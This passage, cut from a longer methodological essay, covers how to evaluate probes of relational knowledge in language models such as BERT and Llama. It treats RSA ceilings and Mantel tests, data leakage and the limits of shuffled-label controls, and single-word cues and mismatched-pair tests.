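- The software version, the number of neighbours, the minimum distance between plotted points, the distance measure, the starting layout and the random seed
- Any earlier processing, such as standardising the dimensions or reducing them with principal component analysis
- The layer, the number of points, and whether they are training or held-out pairs
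- Whether the projection method received the labels
- Which other settings and seeds the researcher tried, and whether the groups survived them

Drawing the points in random order also matters. If the software draws all the functional pairs last, they will cover the others and look like a group. Gawin gives none of the UMAP settings or seeds.

### Measuring the grouping

De Bodt and colleagues advise against basing definite claims or any further computation on a two-dimensional plot. Several measures use the original embeddings instead.

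RSA uses all the distances at once. The silhouette score compares, for each point, the average distance a to its own class with the average distance b to the nearest other class:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score, averaged over all points, ranges from −1 to 1. Nearest-neighbour agreement is the share of each point's closest neighbours that have the same label as the point. When a class splits into distant clusters, this measure is the least affected of the three, since each point still has neighbours of its own class. The distance between the clusters lowers both RSA and the silhouette score.

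Each measure needs its own null distribution from shuffled labels, with a p-value computed as for accuracy. The null value may not be zero. With three classes, for example, the average silhouette on shuffled labels is slightly negative, because b is the smaller of two averages.

For RSA, this procedure is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to check whether cases of a disease that are close in space are also close in time. The researcher shuffles the labels among the concept pairs, rebuilds the table of predicted distances and recomputes the correlation, then repeats this many times. Shuffling the entries of the table one by one would be a mistake, because it could make A the same relation as B, and B the same as C, but A different from C. It would also treat the distances as independent, although each of the 1,080 concept pairs is involved in 1,079 of them. The p-value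 that statistical software normally prints beside a correlation is also calculated as if the distances were independent.

With three equal classes and n concept pairs, the correlations from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of roughly √2/n, or 0.0013 for Gawin's 1,080 test pairs. The frozen model's correlation of 0.04 would then be about 30 standard deviations above zero. Relation type, or something correlated with it, therefore slightly affects the distances in frozen BERT.

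After fine-tuning, the Mantel test is valid only on held-out pairs. If BERT has memorised random labels, its training embeddings will match those labels closely, and reshuffling the labels afterwards will give a tiny p-value even though they are random. To test training pairs, the researcher has to fine-tune BERT again for every shuffle.

### The ceiling on the RSA correlation

A short calculation with ranks gives the ceiling of about 0.82, which Gawin's correlation of 0.77 after fine-tuning comes close to.

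Suppose there are M distances, ranked from smallest to largest, and a share p of them are between concept pairs with the same relation. In the best case, these take all the lowest ranks. Their average rank is pM/2, and the average rank of the others is pM + (1 − p)M/2, so the gap is M/2. The correlation between a two-valued variable and the ranks is this gap times √(p(1 − p)), divided by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is M/√12. This gives

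maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p)).

With three large, equal classes, p is about 1/3 and the maximum correlation is √(2/3), or 0.82. The maximum is 0.87 for two classes and would be only 0.54 for Gawin's nine original relations, so anyone comparing a nine-relation hypothesis with the three-class one should divide each correlation by its own maximum.

The same reasoning gives a more intuitive measure. Let A be the probability that a random same-relation distance is smaller than a random different-relation distance. Then

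correlation = (2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)).

For Gawin's results, A is 52% in the frozen model and 97% in the fine-tuned one.

The second figure is surprisingly high for a model that misclassifies 10% of held-out pairs. Suppose the misclassified pairs sit well inside the wrong groups, divided evenly between them. Two concept pairs with the same relation would then be in the same group 81.5% of the time, and two with different relations 9.25% of the time. If the groups are tight and far apart, the correlation is (0.815 − 0.0925) × 0.816, or 0.59. The correlation over all 3,600 pairs would be 0.74 if every training pair were in the right group. Gawin's 0.77 may therefore have been calculated with training pairs included. Held-out pairs alone could give 0.77 only if most of the misclassified ones lay near the borders between groups.

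### How 79% accuracy and an RSA of 0.04 can coexist

A linear probe can rely on a few directions and ignore the rest. RSA adds up the differences in all directions, so differences in irrelevant directions can outweigh those in relevant ones.

Suppose two equally large classes of points lie in 100 dimensions. Within each class, the points vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the class averages are 2 units apart along the first axis. The best linear boundary lies halfway between the averages, 1 standard deviation from each, so it classifies 84% of points correctly.

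The difference between two points in the same class has a variance of 2 in each dimension, so their squared distance averages 200. For points in different classes, the gap along the first axis adds 2² = 4, giving 204. But squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28 across pairs, so a difference of 4 is almost invisible.

| Measure | Value in the example | Value with unrelated labels |
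|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear boundary | 84% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbour has the same class (1,000 points) | about 60% | 50% |
| Same-class distance is smaller than a different-class one | 54% | 50% |
| RSA correlation | 0.07 | 0 |
| Average silhouette score | 0.01 | 0 |

A similar example roughly reproduces Gawin's figures for frozen BERT. With three classes in 450 dimensions and each class average about 2.3 units from the other two, the best linear classifier is right 79% of the time and the RSA correlation is about 0.04. The example is simpler than the real case, because the dimensions of BERT embeddings vary by very different amounts and Gawin used cosine distances. Still, Gawin's two figures are what we would expect if relation type had a modest, consistent effect on a few of the hundreds of directions.

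Gawin calls knowledge with this pattern of scores "unstructured", which is the wrong word for the two-class example because its structure is very simple. One class is a copy of the other shifted by 2 units along one axis, and the same boundary works for every new point. If a researcher measures distances only along that axis, the RSA correlation rises from 0.07 to 0.40.

The equivalent check on frozen BERT takes little compute. The researcher trains the probe on the training pairs, projects the held-out pairs onto the directions the probe uses (two are enough for three relations), and recomputes the RSA correlation in that projection, with a Mantel test. A clear rise in the correlation would show that the embeddings are organised along those directions, but this organisation might reflect input length or a single-word cue rather than the relation.

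## Checking for data leakage and label bias

Data leakage is common enough that a paper claiming to have excluded it should explain how. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage and related errors, affecting 329 papers in all. By mid-2024 their running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*

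*PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who reimplement published models, recommends shuffling the training labels when a score looks too good. If a model trained on the shuffled labels still scores well above chance, the guide treats this as a possible sign of leakage or a faulty procedure. This is sound advice, but a chance-level score does not show that the data are clean. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) rightly says of one such result that the test found no evidence of leakage but "does not certify its absence".

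### Why the order of the steps matters

Shuffling the labels exposes a leak only if the leak contains information about the shuffled labels. Feature selection on the full dataset is one such leak. It picks features that happen to match the shuffled labels in both the training and test examples, which raises the score above chance. Pretraining text can reveal only the true relation, which doesn't help predict shuffled labels, so the score falls to chance and the control misses the leak.

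The shuffle therefore has to come before every step that uses the labels.

| Problem | Does a shuffle reveal it? | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features or a layer on the full dataset | Yes, if every shuffle repeats the choice | Make the choice on training data only |
| Tuning on the test set | Yes, if every shuffle repeats the tuning | Use the test set once |
| Label present in the input | Yes, if the shuffle comes before the code builds the inputs | Read a sample of the inputs |
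| Duplicate, reversed or reworded pairs across the split | Only if all versions of a pair get the same shuffled label | Remove duplicates and split by group |
| Test facts seen in pretraining | No | Search the pretraining text or make new facts |
| Unequal label frequencies | Yes, they raise the shuffled score | Always predict the most common label |
| Regularities in how labels were assigned | No | Use surface features alone, or labels from another source |

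By this rule, a free shuffle would catch fewer than half of the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish. It can reveal a missing test set and feature selection on the full dataset. It can also reveal preprocessing on the full dataset, but only if that step uses the labels or copies labelled examples. It would usually miss duplicates already in the data, illegitimate features, training data from after the test period, dependent examples and biased sampling.

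Some of the leaks that a randomised-label control misses hardly matter. One is standardising each dimension of the embeddings on all pairs, including the test pairs. Roth found that this kind of preprocessing inflated AUC (the ranking score where guessing gives 0.5) by at most 0.005 on ordinary tables of data.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

A standard textbook example uses 50 data points in two equal classes, each with 5,000 random numbers unrelated to its class. The analysis first picks the 100 numbers that correlate best with the labels across all 50 data points. It then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each held-out point the label of the most similar training point. No classifier can have an error rate below 50% on new data of this kind, yet the average cross-validated error over 50 simulations was 3%.

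The error is so low because the selection had already used the held-out labels. Among 5,000 random numbers, some will correlate with any 50 labels by chance. In a random set of ten examples, the 100 selected numbers had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. It would have been about zero if the selection had not used those ten labels.

Suppose the researcher now adds a randomised-label control.

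| When the shuffle happens | Error with original labels | Error with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| After selecting the 100 numbers | 3% | about 50% |
| Before selecting the 100 numbers | 3% | about 3% |

In the first row, the 100 numbers match the original labels but not the shuffled ones, so the control looks perfect even though the data are noise. In the second row, the selection finds a different 100 numbers that match the shuffled labels just as well, which shows that the procedure would appear to succeed with any labels.

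Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, ran the second version on real measurements. They had the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 from colon tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels 20 times and repeated the gene selection each time. When the selection used all the samples, the cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, without the held-out samples, the error was between 40% and 45%. (Always guessing "tumour" would be wrong 35% of the time, so chance is not 50% here.)

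Data can contain real signal even when the evaluation has a leak. With the true labels and a different classifier, the error was as low as 6.5% under the flawed procedure and about 15% under the correct one. The genes did carry information about the tumours, but less than the flawed procedure suggested.

The equivalent mistake in probing would be to use all the pairs to pick the 50 BERT dimensions most related to the labels. How much this inflates the score depends on the number of features per example. Roth found a negligible effect in typical datasets, but an average rise in AUC of 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten examples. Studies of concept pairs also exceed that ratio. Gawin had 768 dimensions for 3,600 pairs, and Diera and Scherp had 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B for about 5,000 pairs.

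A higher shuffled average doesn't always mean a leak. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, repeating the selection in every shuffle raised the average shuffled score by 0.044, even though the selection used only training data. The real score was far above the shuffled scores with or without this step, so the p-value was 0.042 both times, the lowest possible with 23 shuffles.

### Tuning on the test set

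Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, calculate the effect of comparing 50 methods on the same 200 test examples and reporting the best. If every method has a true accuracy of 86% and their scores are independent, the best score will be 91.2% on average, about five points too high because of luck.

Repeating the whole comparison on shuffled labels would show how much choosing the best of many methods inflates accuracy. With two equal classes and 200 examples, the best of 50 useless methods would score about 58% on average, compared with 50% for a single one. On a test set the size of Gawin's, with 1,080 pairs and three classes, the best would average between 36% and 37%. The inflation would be smaller in practice because real methods make similar mistakes to one another.

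Researchers do much of their tuning by hand. They may look at the test score, change the learning rate and look again, over several weeks. Nobody can repeat that for 100 shuffles of the labels, so they run the control with only the final settings. It then scores at chance and doesn't reveal the leak. The remedy is not to use the test set until every setting is final.

Roth's figures suggest that the problem is worth checking for. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score, rather than picking a configuration at random, raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and raised it in 92% of 2,047 datasets. Part of the rise was therefore a real difference in quality.

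### Labels hidden in the input

Suppose a file of concept pairs has a third column for the relation, and the code joins all three columns by mistake. BERT then receives "wheel, car, mereological", and the probe predicts the relation correctly nearly every time.

If the researcher shuffles the label column in the file before the code builds the inputs, each input contains its shuffled label and accuracy stays near 100%. If the researcher shuffles a separate list of labels after computing the embeddings, each embedding still contains the true label, which no longer matches the label in the list. Accuracy then falls to 33%, and the leak goes unnoticed.

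The usual shortcut for a frozen model, computing the embeddings once and reusing them for every shuffle, therefore can't reveal a label in the input. Rebuilding the inputs from a shuffled file at least once is worthwhile, and would also catch a subtler leak in which the code chooses the carrier sentence according to the relation ("A wheel is part of a car", but "A stove is used for cooking"). Reading 20 of the inputs is an even quicker check.

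If a feature in the data reveals the label, a shuffled-label test can make the leakage look like a genuine finding. *Overview of leakage scenarios in supervised machine learning* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2025) treats such features as a separate class of leakage. In *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leakage, Korkmaz (2026) simulated datasets whose ordinary features carried no information about the outcome, then added a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature. Korkmaz trained a model on each dataset, then shuffled the labels while keeping the model's predictions fixed. The real score was significantly better than the shuffled scores in 100% of the datasets.

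Korkmaz counts these results as detections, because in the simulation only the leak could produce a score above chance. In a real study nobody would know whether the score came from a leak, and the same result would look like genuine signal. Retraining after each shuffle wouldn't help, because the extra feature would still be a copy of the true outcome. Korkmaz acknowledges that this version of the test can't distinguish signal from leakage, and the package searches separately for duplicates and for features that predict the outcome suspiciously well.

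### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Suppose 30% of the test pairs also occur in the training set, and the three relations are equally common. A classifier that only memorises gets the repeated pairs right and guesses on the rest.

| Labels | Accuracy of a perfect memoriser |
|---|---|
| True | 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 53% |
| Shuffled separately for each example | 33% |
| One random label for each unique pair | 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 53% |

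An example-level shuffle gives the two copies of a duplicated example unrelated labels. The resulting score of 33% suggests there is no leakage, even though duplicates account for all 20 points by which the memoriser beats chance on the true labels. If both copies get the same random label, as all occurrences of a word do in a control task, the memoriser can still exploit the duplicates, and its score shows how much they raise accuracy.

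The same arithmetic gives a quick correction. If a probe scores 79% on this test set and gets every copied pair right, its accuracy on the other pairs is (0.79 − 0.30)/0.70, or 70%. Deleting the copies from the test set and scoring again gives the exact figure.

Carrier sentences can create far more overlap. If each pair appears in three sentences and the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the sentences to training, the chance that a test sentence shares its pair with at least one training sentence is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. A model that only memorises pairs would then score about 97% on the true labels and 33% after a sentence-level shuffle. Diera and Scherp avoided this overlap by splitting the data by words.

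Real classifiers gain less from leakage than a perfect memoriser would, sometimes much less. Roth added copies of test examples to the training data of six kinds of classifier and divided the average rise in AUC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 0.44 for logistic regression, 1.01 for nearest neighbours and 1.11 for an unrestricted decision tree. A logistic regression probe on frozen embeddings therefore gains less from leakage than a classifier that can store every example, as a fully fine-tuned BERT probably can. The control with one label per pair measures the gain for the classifier in use.

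Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are harder. PartOf and HasA can produce reversed pairs, and a pair can also reappear in the plural or in different words, such as "cross water" and "get over a river". Such overlap can account for an entire result, as He and colleagues found with variants of single words.

A researcher can deal with most of these cases as follows.

1. Convert both members of each pair to lower case and dictionary form, and put them in alphabetical order. "Wheels, car" and "car, wheel" both become "car, wheel".
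2. Put all pairs with the same result in one group. If a group contains conflicting labels, check the pairs by hand or drop them.
3. Use a different embedding model to find the most similar remaining pairs, and read through them for paraphrases. Where to stop is a matter of judgement.
4. Assign whole groups to training or test.
5. In the control, give each group one random label.

Splitting by single words is stricter, and rules out more than duplicates.

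Some pairs can also be inferred from others. Cao and colleagues point out that a dataset reveals that a relation is transitive if it contains, for example, "poodle, dog", "dog, animal" and "poodle, animal". They argue that a test of whether a model encodes transitivity should use only direct links, so that the probe never trains on indirect ones. Shuffling the labels would hide this problem too, because the three shuffled labels would no longer follow the transitive pattern.

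### Facts the model read in pretraining

BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books long before Gawin assembled the test pairs. If one of those texts states that a wheel is part of a car, the embedding of "wheel, car" may reflect that sentence. Shuffling the labels can't detect this leakage, because accuracy falls to 33% whether the training text covered every test pair or none of them.

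Whether it counts as leakage that a model read a fact in pretraining depends on the claim being tested. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) measures which facts a model learned in pretraining, so having read them is no unfair advantage. For each of 7,731 facts, it uses several statements, only one of them correct, and checks whether the model gives the correct one the highest probability. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) even includes only facts that appear in Wikipedia, so that the models had a chance to learn them.

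A claim that a model has a general representation of the part-whole relation needs to be tested on pairs that were not in the model's training data. A test set of well-known facts is contaminated for this purpose, because the model might have stored a pair such as "wheel, car" as a single association. Success on that pair would then be weak evidence of how the model would treat a pair it wasn't trained on.

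The labels themselves can also end up in the pretraining text. WordNet and ConceptNet have been free to download for many years, so a large web crawl may include a line that joins "wheel" to "car" with the word "PartOf". This is unlikely for BERT, given its pretraining sources, but it is a concern for newer models.

The direct way to check for leakage is to search the pretraining text. Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models have public training data, and about three quarters of BERT's training words came from Wikipedia. A researcher can count the sentences that contain both members of each test pair, then compare accuracy on pairs that never share a sentence with accuracy on pairs that do. The two sets should match in word frequency, because rare words seldom occur together and tend to have poorer embeddings. This search still misses facts that the text states in other words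 or spreads over several sentences.

Many developers keep their training text secret. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a test for multiple-choice questions that needs only the model's probabilities. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, and the method calculates the log-probability of each. If a model has memorised the question from a benchmark, it may assign one order a much higher probability than the rest, so an outlier suggests contamination. The test works only for items with several options in a fixed order, so it can't show whether a model was trained on an ordinary sentence about wheels and cars.

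Invented facts avoid the problem. A researcher could make up an object called a "dax" and write a few hundred sentences that make clear it is a kind of lamp without saying so. After training the model further on these sentences, the researcher tests whether a probe trained on ordinary pairs labels "dax, lamp" as taxonomic. The researcher knows every sentence about daxes in the training data, so the probe's label can't come from a memorised statement of the fact. Real facts that postdate a model's training data are less suitable for probing. BERT was released in 2018, before the word "COVID-19" existed, so a wrong label for "COVID-19, disease" would show only that the word was new to the model.

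### Label frequencies and annotation habits

The shuffled score includes whatever a classifier gains from favouring common labels. This gain can be large. On LAMA, an older test of factual knowledge that asks a model to complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ...", BERT-large was right 32.3% of the time. Kalo and Fichtel cite an earlier finding that always giving the most common answer in the training data is right 17.3% of the time. Shuffling the answers within each relation would reveal this gain, because a model trained on the shuffled answers could still learn which one is most common.

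In the same earlier work, a model with random weights reached 21% after fine-tuning on the training data. Such a model starts with no facts, so the four points above 17% probably came from patterns that connect the questions with their answers. Shuffling the answers would destroy those patterns and bring the score back to about 17%.

Some of the patterns are easy to spot. A later version of LAMA left out facts that a model could guess from a name, such as a person's nationality. Kalo and Fichtel removed facts whose answer is part of the question, such as which sport the Kenya national rugby league team plays.

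Gawin's classes are equally large, so always guessing one label does no better than chance. Regularities in the labels are a more serious possibility. The second member is usually an action in UsedFor and CapableOf pairs and a long phrase in DefinedAs pairs. Suppose a classifier labels a pair functional if its second member is an action and mereological otherwise. If the rule identifies 90% of the functional pairs and no others, the classifier is right on 63% of all pairs (0.9/3 + 1/3) without comparing the two concepts, but on only 33% when the labels are shuffled.

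The simplest check is to train a classifier on surface features alone, such as each word's length, part of speech and ending. If this classifier comes close to the probe's 79%, the probe may have found nothing beyond these features. Shuffling labels within groups that share one of these features tests one regularity at a time. Training a classifier on only one word from each pair tests for single-word cues.

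A researcher could also change the source of the labels. ConceptNet records where each link came from, so the probe could be trained on the crowdsourced links and tested on those from WordNet, which professional lexicographers compiled. Learning a habit peculiar to the crowd workers wouldn't help the probe on the second set. WordNet has no equivalent of UsedFor, so new annotators would have to label the functional pairs, and they should see the two concepts but not ConceptNet's label. They could also write pairs whose form doesn't match their relation, such as a taxonomic pair whose second member is an action ("jogging, exercising"). A probe that has learned only the habit would label that pair functional.

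## Testing whether the probe reads the pair or single words

The most damaging alternative to a relational claim is that the probe uses only one word of the pair. A probe that predicts "taxonomic" whenever the second word is "animal" will usually be right without using the first word, and a shuffled-label control can't detect this.

Levy, Remus and colleagues studied this problem before BERT in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), using several tests that still work on newer models.

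### Classifiers that see only the second word

Levy and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether one word implies another, in a loose sense that covers both "cat, animal" and "flu, fever". The usual method at the time turned each word into a vector based on the words that occur near it, combined the two vectors and trained a classifier on labelled pairs. They tried this method with nine kinds of word vector on five datasets.

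In the first experiment, the classifier received only the identity of y, so it could learn only how often each word occurred in true pairs. Word vectors were then added to its input, and the F1 scores were compared on a random split.

| Dataset | Pairs | True pairs | F1, identity of y only | F1, word vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar nouns, labelled by hand | 2,940 | 880 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
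| BLESS (hypernyms against other relations and random nouns) | 14,547 | 1,337 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| WordNet hypernyms against re-paired ones | 2,770 | 1,385 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 79 relations, each judged to imply or not | 1,692 | 920 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Nouns from medical statements | 12,602 | 945 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

On BLESS, memorising the second word of each pair was enough to reach an F1 of 0.96, and the vectors did not improve on that. The vectors helped most on the WordNet data, where the false pairs recombine words from the true ones, so a single word is less useful for predicting whether a pair is true.

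Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation. To prevent it, they used a lexical split, dividing the vocabulary at random into training words and test words and discarding every pair that mixed the two, which was about half the data. They then compared their best classifier overall with the best one that saw only the vector of y. They also tried the cosine similarity of the two words, which needs no training apart from a threshold.

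| Dataset | Best classifier | Vector of y only | Cosine similarity | Accepting every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar nouns | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| BLESS | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| WordNet hypernyms | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 79 relations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Medical statements | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

In four of the five datasets, ignoring x lowered the score by less than five points. Levy and colleagues conclude that the classifiers did not use most of the information in x.

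The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the F1 from accepting every pair. This is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of test pairs that are true, assumed here to be the same as in the whole dataset. Against this baseline, the evidence looks more uneven. On the similar nouns and the 79 relations, even the best classifier does no better than the baseline, so a small gap between that classifier and the one-word classifier means little. The evidence from BLESS and the medical data is much more convincing, because there the one-word classifier scores far above the baseline and almost as high as the best classifier.

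No test word had occurred in training, so memorised words can't explain these one-word scores. Levy and colleagues suggest that the classifiers recognised "prototypical hypernyms", words that look like the name of a category. To find out what such words have in common, Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, looked for the words and contexts most similar to the weights that a classifier applied to the hypernym. Few of the words came from the training data, but many of the contexts were phrases with "such as", as in "animals such as cats". A word that often precedes "such as" looks like a hypernym whatever the other word is, so this cue still works under a lexical split.

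### Mismatched pairs

Levy and colleagues tested the suspicion by combining the first word of one true pair in the test set with the second word of another, which gives false pairs such as "banana, animal". They left out any combination that was itself among the true pairs. A classifier that has learned the relation should accept the true pairs and reject the mismatched ones.

Recall is the share of true pairs that a classifier accepts, and match error is the share of mismatched pairs that it accepts. Across all datasets and classifiers, the two were almost the same:

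match error = 0.935 × recall.

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the false ones. Although it received both words, its output would depend very little on whether they belonged together.

They also built classifiers that used the similarity of x and y. The factor relating match error to recall fell from 0.935 to 0.618, so a recall of 80% would correspond to a match error of about 49%, but the F1 scores improved only slightly.

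The problem extends beyond hypernyms. In the dataset with 79 relations, 77% of the true pairs involve other relations, and y is often a part ("chair, legs") or a quality ("coat, warmth"). The classifiers gave weight to contexts such as "their" and "of", which suggest that a word names something that other things have. A probe for part-whole relations could use the same shortcut.

### Why some linear probes can't detect a relation

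Roller and Erk give a short derivation. Suppose the input is the vector of x followed by the vector of y. A linear classifier multiplies every number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Calling the weights for the first half a and those for the second half b, the score is

score(x, y) = a·x + b·y + constant.

The first term depends only on x and the second only on y, so the classifier can add up evidence about each word but can't use evidence that depends on both words together. Using the difference y − x as the input doesn't help, because a weighted difference also splits into one term for each word.

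It follows that

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal),

because each side contains the same four word terms. If the classifier accepts pairs with a positive score and accepts both pairs on the left, the total is positive, so at least one of the mismatched pairs on the right must also have a positive score. Better word vectors or more training data can't change this.

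Levy and colleagues reach the same conclusion for support vector machines, which score a new pair by comparing it with training pairs. The linear version adds the similarity of the two first words to the similarity of the two second words, and never compares x with y. Levy and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that polynomial versions have the same flaw. Squaring the sum produces a product of the two similarities, which lets the classifier respond to combinations of x and y. If their quadratic classifiers still accepted mismatched pairs, the cause was what the classifiers learned rather than a limit on what they could represent.

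### When a transformer reads both words together

Gawin's probe is also linear, but the derivation doesn't apply to it because its input is a CLS embedding of both words together, which can contain information that depends on the combination. If one of the embedding's 768 numbers were high only when the first word named a part of the second, a linear probe could use that number.

This shows only that the probe could detect the relation. The same embedding may also contain each word's type, and training gives weight to anything that predicts the labels.

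The equation above offers a way to check. For two true pairs of the same relation, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the researcher computes the probe's score for that relation on the true pairs and on the two mismatched ones, then takes

D = score(x₁, y₁) + score(x₂, y₂) − score(x₁, y₂) − score(x₂, y₁).

If the probe only adds up evidence about single words, D is zero. If the true pairs score 3 and 2 and the mismatched ones −1 and −2, D is (3 + 2) − (−1 − 2) = 8. An average D well above zero over many such sets of four pairs would show that the probe responds to how the words are paired, though perhaps only to whether they share a topic.

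### Hypernyms seen and unseen in training

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, designed a test of BERT that should have ruled out single-word cues. They paired nouns with nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable), and half the pairs were true. For the false pairs, they replaced the right category with a wrong one of the same broad kind, so "robin" might appear with "fish" but not with "tool".

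BERT processed the two words of each pair separately, each in its own Wikipedia sentence. The probe could still combine them, because it received both embeddings, their difference and their element-by-element product, and it had a hidden layer.

The first word of every test pair was new to the probe. The category had occurred in training in only one of the two settings.

| Input to the probe | Category seen in training | Category not seen |
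|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings of both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT embedding of the category only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Fixed word vectors of both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |

The category-only baseline scored at chance (50%) in both settings, so the researchers had good reason to think the dataset was free of the cue that Levy and colleagues had found. But the main probe scored 34 points lower when the categories were new, and BERT then did no better than fixed word vectors.

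The baseline probably didn't reveal the problem because it could detect only cues that work without the first word. "Bird" occurs in both true and false pairs, so by itself it doesn't predict the label. But a probe can learn a separate rule for each category. For example, when the second word is "bird", it classifies the pair as true if the first word's embedding resembles those of the birds in its training data. A probe with nine such rules needs both words and handles new birds well, but it has no rule for a category missing from training. Ravichander and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits all three rows of the table.

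*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) warns that a failed baseline of this kind shows only that the dataset "is not broken in one specific way". Mismatched pairs would also have missed the problem, because the probe's rule for "fish" correctly rejects "robin". Shuffled labels would have missed it too, and a researcher who tested only familiar categories could have reported 92.8% on the true labels and 50% on shuffled ones.

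The result is weaker evidence about BERT than about the probe. There were only nine categories, so the probe in the second setting had to learn the general concept of a hypernym from fewer than nine examples. A better test would need many more example hypernyms.

### Six relations with no shared words

Cao and colleagues used 8,159 dictionary words from 352 articles in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. Their study covers six relations and a class of unrelated pairs. They split the data by dictionary word, so that "leg" and "legs" were always on the same side of the split. They also removed pairs whose words occurred in the same sentence, because a probe might otherwise learn from the shared context.

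For each relation r, the probe computes

score = wᵀ W v,

where w and v are the embeddings of the two words and W is a table of weights for that relation. Each weight multiplies one number from w by one number from v, which gives exactly the link between the words that a sum of separate terms lacks.

To find out how much of the F1 score came from label frequencies, the researchers trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted that score. For hypernymy in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.49 on the model's vectors and about 0.24 on random ones, which leaves a net score of 0.25. They calculated net scores this way for all relations. ModernBERT, a newer model of BERT's type, and LLaDA, a diffusion model, use the context on both sides of a word. Llama uses only the preceding context, and fastText gives each word a fixed vector.

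| Relation | Example | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | robin, bird | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | bird, robin | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | leg, body | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | body, leg | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | coach, bus | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | day, night | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
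| Unrelated | | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The scores for actual relations were low but positive. The probes were best at recognising that two words were unrelated. Llama scored highest on the four relations that have a direction, while fixed word vectors did on antonymy. When the probe also had to give the reverse relation for the reversed pair, Llama's net score was 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.07 for the two part-whole relations.

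Cao and colleagues also hid either the word or its context before computing the embeddings. For hypernymy in Llama, hiding the word lowered the score by 0.17 on average, and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, the context mattered more. These results show where the information about each word came from, but not whether the probe combined the two words.

Even this probe could use single-word cues. If all embeddings share a common component, as they often do in language models, multiplying that component of w by v gives a term that depends on v alone. Cao and colleagues report no one-word baseline. Single-word cues should help most with relations that have a direction. A general word such as "object" in second place suggests hypernymy, for example, while synonyms can come in either order.

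One of their results counts against this explanation. They trained the probes only on direct hypernyms, then tested them on indirect ones between two and nine steps away. Hypernyms become more general with distance, so a cue based on generality should have become more reliable. But the net scores fell with distance, and Llama's dropped below zero at nine steps.

The low scores for synonyms and antonyms contrast with the much higher scores Diera and Scherp got from the same Llama model, also without shared words. The two studies differ in their data, measures and choice of layer, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The gap could also arise because Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence. Llama may represent a relation mainly when it processes the two words together, and embeddings from separate sentences would then miss it. Gawin's design is closer to Diera and Scherp's, so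 the low scores from separate sentences don't show that Gawin's 79% came from single words.

### Wrong pairs as a control for grammar

*Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses mismatched words to study grammatical relations in attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Researchers rank the heads, of which the smaller BERT has 144, by how well they link, for example, a verb to its subject. But a head can rank high just because it links words that often occur together.

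One of the two controls pairs the verb with a random, unrelated word from the same sentence and labels them as verb and subject. The other changes a word's form, for example from "introduced" to "introduction", which breaks the grammar but keeps most of the meaning. A head that still links the words under these controls is probably not responding to grammar, so its rank was lowered.

With the new rankings, the rate at which the top five heads predicted false relations fell by 11.7 percentage points for BERT and 12.7 for the related model RoBERTa. Some of this improvement follows directly from the method, which penalises heads for this kind of error. It is more persuasive that accuracy rose on correct pairs whose words occur together fewer than five times in Wikipedia, by 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa, and didn't fall on ordinary correct pairs.

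Mismatched pairs test whether a method that works on true pairs also accepts false ones. This control is easy to confuse with a label shuffle because both use wrong labels, but shuffling changes what a probe learns in training.

### Verb phrases in ConceptNet

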